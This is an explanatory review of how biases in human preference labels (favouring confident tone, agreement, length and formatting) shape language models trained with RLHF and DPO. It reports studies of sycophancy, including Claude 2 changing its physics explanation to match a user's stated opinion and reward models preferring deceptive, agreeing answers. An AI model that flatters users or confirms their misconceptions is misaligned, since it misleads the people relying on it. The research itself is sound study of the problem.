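# Biases in human preference labels and their effect on language models

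## How pairwise preference labels are made and used

A preference label records which of two answers to the same question a person judged better. The companies and research groups that build language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) collect very large numbers of these labels to train models towards answers that people like and to rank finished models against each other. Annotators, the people who do the judging, may be paid workers, experts or volunteers on a public website. Annotators of all kinds also respond to qualities that nobody meant to reward, such as a confident tone, agreement with the asker's opinions, length and tidy formatting. They sometimes favour these qualities at the expense of accuracy, and a model trained on their choices can learn to produce these qualities along with the intended ones.

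### One comparison from start to finish

A comparison starts with a prompt, the text a user sends to a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers using OpenAI's public test page, and annotators wrote the rest. Annotators therefore usually judged answers to someone else's question and had to guess what that person wanted. At Anthropic, annotators wrote their own prompts in a running conversation with the model, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). This removes the guesswork but may increase the risk of sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy). In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning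 from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised September 2026), Lambert credits John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, with asking whether, given that risk, the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answers.

Next, one model generates two answers, with some randomness in its choice of words so that they differ, or two models generate one each. The annotator can only prefer something that is on the screen. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how narrow the choice can be. They drew answers to everyday requests from 21 models, four at a time, and had another language model classify the values each answer expressed. On average only 15% of these sets of four contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values. An annotator with a traditional outlook would mostly have had nothing to vote for, and the resulting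 labels would show no trace of that. (The classifying model was right 80 to 91% of the time on answers whose leaning the researchers already knew, so the figure is approximate, but the gap is far too large to be a classification artefact.)

The amount of guidance annotators receive varies. OpenAI screened about 40 contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Anthropic's team mostly left annotators to their own intuitions. The team asked for the "more helpful and honest" answer and told annotators that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. These annotators often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

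Finally, the annotator picks one answer. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback methods, explains why collectors ask for a choice rather than a numerical score. People find it hard to reduce a text to a single number, their numbers vary, and the numbers may not separate two answers of similar quality. Rankings are easier to collect, and each one can yield many pairs. OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

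*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes the stored record as a prompt, a pair of responses and a label for the one the annotator preferred. Anthropic's interface let annotators say how strongly they preferred a response, but the team used this only to discard the weakest preferences and then counted all the others equally. The annotator's reason for the choice is usually not recorded. Suppose one answer gives the correct dose of a medicine in a plain sentence and the other gives a wrong dose in a neatly formatted list. An annotator who picks the list for its layout leaves the same record as one who looked up the dose and got it wrong. Lambert also points out that the preferred answer was only better than the alternative shown, and both may be false.

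### Four public datasets

A preference dataset is a collection of such records, and four public ones come up again and again in research on annotation.

- **HH-RLHF** is the Anthropic data. Bai and colleagues hired US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, along with freelancers from Upwork, and asked them to choose the more helpful and honest answer or, in a separate part where they tried to provoke the model, the more harmful one.
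- **PRISM** comes from Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, who paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to score up to four answers at once on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", deliberately without guidelines on what a good answer is.
- **Chatbot Arena** is a public website, described by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, where volunteers type any prompt they like and vote between two models whose names stay hidden until after the vote. There is no grading rubric.
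- **Community Alignment** is the work of Zhang and colleagues, who collected 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. To widen the choice, they had a model write answers that deliberately differ in the values they express, and 44% of the annotations include a written explanation.

Preference datasets differ widely in how many people labeled them. Chiang and colleagues count 143 annotators for HH-RLHF and about 90,000 for their own site, Chatbot Arena, by January 2024, when it had about 240,000 votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a later total of more than 3 million votes. At one stage of Anthropic's HH-RLHF project, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. With so few people, one person's habits can strongly affect the data. Researchers can convert PRISM's scores into pairs by treating the higher-scored answer as preferred,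 but they can't recover scores from pairs.

### From labels to scores

All the main uses of these records rest on one formula, the Bradley–Terry model. Give each answer a numerical score $r$. The model assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, the annotator should pick A 50% of the time. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability of picking A is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 1/1.37$, or about 73%. If it is higher by 2, the probability is about 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so only the difference between them matters.

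The oldest of the uses in language-model training is the reward model, a model that learns from preferences to give any answer a score. Developers show it the pairs and adjust it to make the following quantity small, where $r_w$ is the score of the answer the annotator chose and $r_l$ the score of the other:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point lower, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the annotator's choice. The scores can become quite good predictors of annotators' choices. Bai and colleagues compared score gaps with the choices annotators made and found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the formula closely.

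The reward model then replaces the annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Judged by annotators' preferences, the method works very well. OpenAI's annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

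*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to do without the separate reward model. The trick is algebraic, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the steps. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty on drift. For any reward $r$, the best possible outcome of RLHF is a model $\pi^*$ with

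$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so $Z(x)$ cancels because it depends on the prompt and not on the answer. An answer's score then measures how much more likely the new model is to write it than the old one was. Developers put this score into the loss above and train the language model directly on the pairs. This is simpler than RLHF and takes less computation, but it also teaches the language model whatever the labels favour, with no separate reward model that anyone could test first.

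Ranking models uses the same formula, but with one score per model instead of one per answer. Chatbot Arena fits these scores to its votes to produce a public leaderboard.

### How much developers still rely on people

By 2026, human comparisons are one of several sources of training signal. In AI feedback, which *Constitutional AI* helped to start, a language model picks the better answer. Lambert puts the cost of an AI judgement at less than a cent, and that of a single human preference at around one US dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result, and developers reward the model for correct answers without collecting preferences.

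Lambert reports, however, that companies still see human data as a substantial competitive advantage, and he cites NVIDIA's use of human preferences alongside model-generated feedback. Leading developers have not made public how they mix the two, so his account is only an informed reading of the industry. He also offers a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. This may well hold as a comparison, but human labels are not free of bias, and he warns in the same book of sycophancy, verbosity and formatting habits in them.

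### When a preference counts as a bias

An annotation bias is a systematic tendency of labels to favour a feature that the people collecting them did not intend to reward. Its effect differs from that of random error. If annotators mistakenly choose the worse answer in a random one out of five comparisons, the better answer still wins 80% of the time, and with enough labels its score ends up about 1.4 higher. But if 60% of annotators choose the worse answer whenever it is longer, that answer's score ends up about 0.4 higher, and collecting ten times as many labels only makes the wrong result more precise.

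High agreement between annotators does not rule out bias, because annotators who all favor long answers will agree with each other. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

Labels alone can't be used to tell whether a preference is a bias. If annotators favour longer answers, the longer answers may be better. Calling the preference a bias requires a standard from outside the label, such as an expert's check of the facts or a statement of what the collectors wanted. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes two aims that collectors can have. Under a prescriptive approach, collectors write down one view of what is right and annotators apply it. Under a descriptive approach, annotators give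 their own views and the dataset works like an opinion survey. PRISM is descriptive by design, so a participant's preference for warm, chatty answers is the kind of data it was built to collect. Chatbot Arena has no rubric either, so a vote for the chattier model breaks none of its rules. The preference becomes a bias when someone reads the leaderboard as a ranking of accuracy. The stated aim of HH-RLHF was honesty as well as helpfulness, so a preference for answers with dead links is a fault in its labels.

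Sometimes the instructions cause labeling errors. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in the training data when it conflicted with other goals, but in their final evaluations they asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". An annotator who faithfully followed the training priority could produce a label that the same team would later mark down, and retraining that annotator would not fix the problem.

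Annotators also often sincerely differ in taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. The researchers set aside pairs where every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference, and still found disagreement about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Three of them then read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

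| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Task:** prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| **Style:** amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| **Style:** format | 20% | 32% |
| **Style:** aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| **Style:** complexity | 10% | 10% |
| **Refusals:** safety | 16% | 0% |
| **Refusals:** model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| **Refusals:** one answer complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
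| **Refusals:** two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| **Errors:** false or broken content | 14% | 24% |

Many of these disputes have no right answer. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and got 356 words from one model and 53 from another. Another user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program), and one answer described such a server in the first person while the other displayed a command prompt.

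The percentages are rough because the samples were small, the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators, and they agreed with each other only moderately about which causes applied. People may also have good reasons to differ over length while still favouring long answers as a group, and the researchers acknowledge earlier evidence of this bias. Taste is a less convincing explanation for the bottom row of the table, where annotators split even though an answer contained false or broken content. Some may not have noticed the error, or may not have thought it mattered much.

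## Confident wording and missed factual errors

Annotators rarely give reasons for their labels, so a label doesn't show whether someone who chose a false answer missed the mistake or noticed it but didn't mind. Better fact-checking helps only with missed mistakes. Confident wording could contribute in both cases, because it can make a false claim look true and some people may simply enjoy reading it.

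Two experiments in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) support a narrower claim than the common summary that annotators prefer assertive text to truthful text.

### Which errors lower an overall score

The first experiment used 900 texts, some written by people and some generated by four language models from 2023. The tasks were summarising news articles, writing product descriptions for Amazon listings and answering how-to questions. One group of annotators checked each text for ten types of error: factual mistakes, misrepresenting the request, self-contradiction, refusing a reasonable request, irrelevance, repetition, wrong format or length, bad grammar, harmful content, and acting beyond a chatbot's limits (for example, offering to make a phone call). A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought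 important. Annotators saw two texts at a time but scored each separately, without choosing between them. The researchers pooled four judgements per text, averaging the overall scores and taking the majority verdict on errors.

They then fitted a Lasso regression, a method that predicts the overall score from the errors and drops any error that adds too little to the prediction. Each text starts from a base score $b$ and loses $w_j$ points if it contains error $j$. Write $y_i$ for the score that annotators gave text $i$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the text contains the error and 0 if not. In its usual form the method picks the weights that minimise

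$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i - \big(b - \sum_j w_j x_{ij}\big)\Big)^2 + \alpha\sum_j |w_j|$$

The first part measures the prediction error. The second penalizes every weight, so a weight that barely improves the predictions becomes exactly zero. The researchers set the penalty strength $\alpha$ to 0.01.

Six of the ten error types had a nonzero weight. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual mistakes and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. The four types with zero weight were also the rarest. Annotators hardly saw any harmful content or bad grammar, so the result doesn't mean that they tolerate either.

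The counts behind these weights are small. Going by the published rates, annotators marked about 54 of the 900 texts as factually wrong and only about 17 as refusals. Refusals had the largest weight even though the Lasso penalty shrinks the weights of rare errors most, and the weights changed little when the researchers left out one error type at a time. Still, 17 texts are too few to estimate the weight of refusals precisely.

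Annotators may have given factual mistakes little weight simply because they missed them, rather than because they were indifferent to truth. Refusals are obvious, but a wrong date is hard to spot without looking it up. On an agreement scale where 1 is perfect, annotators reached 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual mistakes. They also had little time to look things up. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for scoring a pair of texts and £0.60 for checking a pair for errors, and median earnings were more than £13 an hour. A typical annotator therefore spent less than a minute and a half scoring two texts, or less than three minutes checking both for every type of error. The scorers were not asked to check facts.

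Annotators' judgments of individual errors can also be biased. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators scored these answers lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. But they also marked these answers as factually wrong more often, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that annotators form a general impression first and that this impression influences all their other judgments.

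This makes another result hard to interpret. Annotators who checked for errors before giving an overall score gave scores that matched the errors more closely than the other group's scores did. Checking for errors may have led them to give errors more weight, or a bad overall impression may have both lowered their scores and led them to mark more errors.

### Confident and cautious versions

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added instructions to the prompts and hid these instructions from annotators. They told the model to answer some prompts "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if unfamiliar with the topic, and others "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if very knowledgeable. Two other instructions were to use simple or complex language, and some prompts had no added instruction. The experiment produced 1,500 answers, with Llama 2 13B Chat (a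 model from Meta) replacing the human writers. Separate groups marked errors, gave overall scores, and rated how assertive and complex each answer was.

Because a change of tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes, the researchers themselves checked 300 answers for each error type. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the rates below exclude refusals.

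| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, per annotators | Factual errors, per authors | Misrepresents request, per annotators | Misrepresents request, per authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

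The authors found the fewest factual errors in cautious answers, which tended to be shorter and claim less, and the most in assertive ones. Annotators ranked the three tones in the opposite order. They marked errors at more than half the authors' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. The pattern was similar when the authors ignored the instructions and grouped the answers by how assertive they sounded.

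Complex language did not have the same effect. Annotators marked about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, while the authors found somewhat fewer in the complex ones.

A lack of fact-checking can't fully explain the errors annotators missed, because they also missed repetition, which they could have spotted without looking anything up. The authors found repetition in 10.5% of assertive answers, while annotators found it in 1.2%. A good first impression probably made annotators less critical in general.

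The link with assertiveness rests on small samples. The reported percentages match 6 wrong answers out of 48 cautious ones, 12 out of 59 ordinary ones (written with no instruction) and 14 out of 57 assertive ones, so each rate is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way. Chance could easily explain why annotators fell further short on assertive answers than on ordinary ones. It is a less likely explanation for the contrast between assertive and cautious answers, and the overall shortfall is too large to be chance.

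Majority voting also understates how often individual annotators notice mistakes. If each of four annotators has a one in five chance of spotting a mistake, and a tie counts as half a detection, the mistake shows up in the pooled verdict only about one time in ten. The experts here had also proposed the hypothesis. They could see the tone of each answer and may have checked the confident ones more closely. They describe their checks as a useful estimate but not strictly unbiased.

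### Do people prefer assertive text to truthful text?

The popular summary relies on another result from the same experiment, a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and overall scores (0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one). The correlation for complexity was 0.53. Squaring 0.68 gives 0.46, so a little under half of the variation in overall scores is associated with assertiveness.

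The researchers point out that they can't tell whether assertive wording raises the score or good answers come across as more assertive. The second possibility is serious because of how the question was worded. Under the heading "Persuasiveness", annotators rated how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a good answer is usually more persuasive than a bad one, whatever its tone.

The hidden instructions changed the content of answers as well as their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model normally gave a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin, described how to make ordinary gin, and suggested looking at a recipe website. An annotator would be right to give that answer a low score. Across the experiment, cautious answers received the worst overall scores, while the assertive instruction raised scores only slightly. This suggests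 that annotators penalized answers for sounding unsure (or for being unhelpful) more than they rewarded them for sounding sure.

It helps to write the two explanations down. Let $\hat{T}$ be how accurate an answer seems to the annotator, and $A$ how assertive it sounds. A very simple model of the overall score is

$$\text{score} = a\,\hat{T} + b\,A$$

Assertiveness can raise the score indirectly, by making the answer seem more accurate, which raises $\hat{T}$, or directly, if $b$ is above zero. To claim that people prefer assertive text to truthful text is to claim that $b$ is large compared with $a$. The error rates in the table are evidence only about $\hat{T}$, and the correlation of 0.68 combines both effects with real differences in quality. To measure $b$, researchers would have to tell annotators which answers were false and see whether they still favoured confident false answers over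 hesitant true ones. Hosking and colleagues did not do this in either experiment.

The experiments do establish that crowdworkers with a few minutes per pair miss most of the factual mistakes in fluent answers. They also give fair evidence that annotators miss more when the text is assertive than when it is cautious, and that answers which sound assertive tend to get better scores. For anyone training a model, this is bad enough, since a label that rewards an unnoticed falsehood does its damage whatever the annotator would have wanted. The models date from 2023, so their error rates are history, but three minutes is still a short time in which to check two answers. (The researchers also saw signs that Llama 2, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than its quality justified, but it differed from the comparison models in other ways.)

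### Hedging in preference datasets

If annotators rewarded confidence for its own sake, phrases such as "I'm certain" should appear more often in the answers they chose than in those they rejected. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, checked this in four datasets used to train an open reward model: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, OpenAI's WebGPT and summarisation comparisons, and a set of pairs that its publisher labels synthetic. They had already collected 76 expressions of certainty and 105 hedges from popular chatbots' answers, and they measured how often each kind of language appeared in the chosen and rejected answers.

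Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72% of chosen answers and 2.95% of rejected ones, the opposite of what we would expect if annotators preferred confident wording. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. When Zhou and colleagues compared the types directly, annotators chose plain text 9% more often than text expressing certainty. They chose hedged text 8% less often than text expressing certainty and 9% less often than plain text. The researchers conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not in favor of certainty.

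In 10,000 comparisons, hedges would appear in about 447 chosen answers and 502 rejected ones. This difference is small, and it may not come from a bias against hedging. When the same researchers gave chatbots multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers with an expression of certainty were correct, against 32% of those with a hedge. If the hedged answers in the preference datasets were also wrong more often, annotators who knew the facts would reject them more often. Accuracy would then be a confounder, a factor linked to both hedging and the labels that could make hedging seem to influence the labels when it doesn't. The comparison doesn't hold accuracy fixed, so it can't rule this out. Attitudes to hedging may also differ between datasets, which the combined percentages would hide.

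The same bias was much stronger in the reward model. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged openings scored −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a preference for the plain one more than 99% of the time, though scoring unfinished answers is an unusual use of a reward model.

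Another of their experiments suggests why saying "I'm certain" brings no extra benefit. Twenty-five people in the United States read trivia questions about capitals, along with the opening of a reply from an imaginary AI called Marvin, and decided whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up. The researchers chose countries whose capitals few people know, so that participants had little to judge by except the wording.

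Participants relied on 89% of replies that expressed certainty, 86% of plain ones, and fewer than 10% of hedged ones. Milder wording fell in between, at 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 44% for "I think it's". A plain statement already sounds certain, so a model can sound fully confident just by leaving out the hedge. This fits the results of Hosking's second experiment, where caution lowered scores a lot and extra assertiveness raised them only a little.

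### The confidence heuristic

Psychologists studied the appeal of confident advice long before chatbots. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated (for example, about 70% of the stocks he gave a 70% chance rose). The other gave more extreme estimates than his record justified. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. According to an early account of the work, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), two thirds preferred to hire him, although both advisers were right about the same number of stocks.

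Price and Stone attributed this to a confidence heuristic, the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence changed how many correct calls participants thought each had made, which is the indirect route in the formula above. The students believed the more confident adviser was also more accurate, so they weren't knowingly choosing confidence at the expense of accuracy.

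People can stop treating confidence as a sign of accuracy when they learn that a confident person was wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie had participants judge two witnesses to a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society's account, participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about something else that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argued from later experiments that people rely on confidence only until they get evidence of how well it matches accuracy.

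So we would expect people to use confidence as a shortcut only when they have no evidence about accuracy. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested this in *Cheap talk and credibility* by varying the evidence. In their second study, 377 people (mostly students) guessed the weights of strangers from photographs. Each had a fictional adviser who was always right or always wrong, and who expressed high or low confidence. After each guess, some participants learned whether the adviser had been right, some never did, and some could give up one lottery ticket to find out. They could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

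With free feedback, participants rated advisers who were wrong as less credible if they were confident (2.39) than if they were hesitant (2.98). Without feedback, participants rated confident advisers as more credible than hesitant ones (3.54 against 3.20), whether or not the advisers were right. They also moved 93% of the way from their own estimate to a confident adviser's, but only 60% of the way to a hesitant one's.

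The paying group is the closest to an annotator's situation, because an annotator who looks something up loses time that could go on the next paid task. Confident advisers were no more accurate than hesitant ones, but only 35% of people with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. Those who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser and 42% towards a hesitant one. Among those who did buy it, the adviser's confidence made no difference, but people chose whether to buy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

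Annotators often never learn whether the answer they chose was true, so a confident falsehood doesn't make them trust its author less. The comparison with these advisers is imperfect, because the advisers gave numerical confidence levels and were supposedly human. But Zhou and colleagues found something similar with Marvin, in versions of the game where participants saw the full answer and then learned whether it was right.

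When Marvin's wording matched his accuracy, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, he gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 questions, and participants relied on such answers 73% of the time. His wording was reliable again for the next 30 questions, but they made the right decision only 86% of the time. Participants who instead saw five needlessly hesitant answers recovered to 98%. So people do react to misplaced confidence, but it can impair their judgement even after it stops. Each version had only 25 participants, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth to screen out people who weren't trying.

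Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was highly certain. Price and Stone's third experiment, however, had suggested that the preference for an overconfident adviser is stronger among people who score high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard. The two traits aren't identical, so both results may be right, but they give little reason to assume that thoughtful annotators will be immune to confident wording.

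The kind of uncertainty may also matter. In a conference poster, Lohre (2020) compared leaders who said they were unsure with leaders who said the matter was uncertain. Saying they were unsure lowered their perceived competence much more, even though participants claimed to prefer honest reports of both kinds to a show of confidence. Many of the hedges that Marvin's users distrusted were personal ("I'm not sure, maybe it's"). A model that writes "the evidence is mixed" might lose less trust than one that writes "I'm not sure", but neither experiment tested that.

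### When annotators can check

Giving annotators the means to check facts should help if the main problem is that they don't notice mistakes, but it is not enough by itself. In Hosking's experiments, error-checkers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and they still missed most of the mistakes that the authors found.

In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied a task in which annotators are given a document and a summary of it, and judge whether the document supports the summary. Under the strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou suspected that annotators instead pass a summary if most of it is right.

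The researchers had five language models judge each sentence separately, then combined the sentence scores by taking either the minimum, which is the strict rule, or the average. If one sentence in a three-sentence summary is false, the minimum is 0 and the average is 0.67. The human verdicts followed the average more closely than the minimum with all five models on two of the four datasets, and with three of the five models on the other two. The gaps were modest. With the largest model, the correlation on one dataset was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the minimum. Because a model's mistake on one sentence distorts the minimum more than the average, the researchers also had someone label 492 sentences by hand, and concluded that the models were accurate enough for the comparison to hold.

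More direct evidence came from summaries that annotators had labeled faithful but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labeled faithful, depending on the dataset. A reviewer checked a sample and confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful, so annotators had accepted summaries with errors they could have caught by reading the document. The researchers did not vary tone, so the result does not test the effect of assertive wording. It is also unclear from the labels whether annotators overlooked the unfaithful sentences or noticed them and accepted the summaries anyway because the rest was good.

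Annotators probably miss some errors because catching them takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who were checking labels suggested by an AI had a weak tendency to report too few errors, which saved them work. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Annotators' attitudes towards AI also affected how they treated its suggestions, even though the task had objectively right answers.

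## Agreement, length and formatting

Agreement, length and formatting are harder to judge than a confident tone because each often improves an answer. Users are right about many things, a longer answer can contain more information, and a list can be easier to follow than a paragraph. The most useful experiments are therefore those where researchers knew independently which answers were correct.

### Agreement in preference data

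In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2 a broadly correct explanation of why the sun looks white from space. When the user added "I really like the argument", Claude 2 called it a strong scientific argument. When the user claimed to dislike it, Claude 2 objected to its "flawed premise" and got the physics wrong. All five chatbots in the study similarly adjusted their answers to the user, so the researchers looked for a cause in the preference labels.

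They drew 15,000 pairs at random from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features. It decided, for example, which answer was more truthful, better written, more concise, friendlier or more authoritative. Two of the questions asked which answer agreed better with the "preferences, biases, and beliefs" that the user had stated or implied. For each feature $i$, let $\phi_i$ be 1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are level. The researchers then fitted weights $\alpha_i$ to the annotators' choices:

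$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap between the two scores broken down into features. The weight for agreement describes how much agreement matters between two answers that GPT-4 considered level on everything else, including truthfulness and quality of writing. (The method also assumes in advance that most weights are close to zero, much like the penalty in Hosking's regression, so it may understate the effects a little.)

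No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Agreement with the user remained among the strongest predictors when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or removed one of the other features, although an authoritative tone predicted choices better in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made annotators more likely to choose an answer. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

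A shift of 6 percentage points is small in any one comparison, but over 10,000 comparisons between otherwise equal answers, it would give one side 5,600 wins and the other 4,400. A reward model can easily learn from such a consistent difference.

It is less clear that the annotators were rewarding sycophancy. Nobody independently checked the facts in these answers, so the analysis controls for truthfulness only as far as GPT-4 could recognise it. If these users were right more often than wrong, answers that agreed with them were also more likely to be accurate, and any accuracy that GPT-4 missed could show up as an effect of agreement. The researchers looked over GPT-4's labels by hand and got similar results with Claude 2, but Claude 2 may well have missed some of the same errors.

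The questions about agreement covered users' preferences as well as their beliefs. If a user mentions being vegetarian, an answer with vegetarian recipes suits that user better, and annotators are right to favour it. Some unknown part of the effect therefore comes from annotators correctly preferring more useful answers.

A separate question is whether such labels explain how finished chatbots behave. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five families of open models. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models, which have only learned to continue text, but present in every checkpoint with later training. Because that training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, the finding is consistent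 with preference labels contributing to the behaviour but does not prove that they do.

### Convincing answers that confirm a mistake

Sharma's team also tested people's choices against known facts. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. About half came from an existing test of truthfulness and a podcast on health myths. The team generated the rest with GPT-4, and one researcher checked those using web searches. In each prompt, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment.

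Crowdworkers chose between an answer that explained why the user was wrong and one that argued that the user was right. To make the false arguments persuasive, the researchers told a model to deceive its readers, sampled 4,096 attempts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the correct answers. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, for 1,330 judgements in total. None of them was the user in the prompt, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

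People tended to choose the correct answer, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues describe the overall result only in general terms, saying that people preferred the sycophantic answer "a non-negligible fraction of the time". They also report that the reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare "I don't think that's right" 95% of the time. For the hardest group of misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer above a full correction 45% of the time.

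These crowdworkers had no stake in the user's belief and could not check it. A wrong choice most likely means that the false argument convinced them, so the experiment measures how well people detect a persuasive false argument more than whether they like agreement. The test was also deliberately severe, because it used the best of 4,096 attempts at deception, and few ordinary answers are selected that way.

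Accuracy here did not depend on the annotators' choices, but some of the hardest items are debatable. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to a claim being true, and the hardest group includes the claims that all rocks are solid and that human diets have got worse because of processed food. They acknowledge that a few of the claims they treated as misconceptions may be true, so an annotator who sided with the user on one of those may have been right.

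There is little direct evidence on how users perceive the sycophantic answers they receive. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and concludes that current research does not evaluate human perception. That is a little too strong, because Sharma's crowdworkers did judge sycophantic answers, though not ones addressed to them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites four studies from 2024 to 2026 for the claim that systems which rarely challenge mistaken premises feel less trustworthy. It also cites a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed a deterioration in a model's behaviour on giving short-term preferences too much weight.

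If both claims are right, people may pick the agreeable answer in a single comparison but gradually lose trust in an adviser who never disagrees. Pairwise preference labels would miss that loss of trust because each one records only a single comparison.

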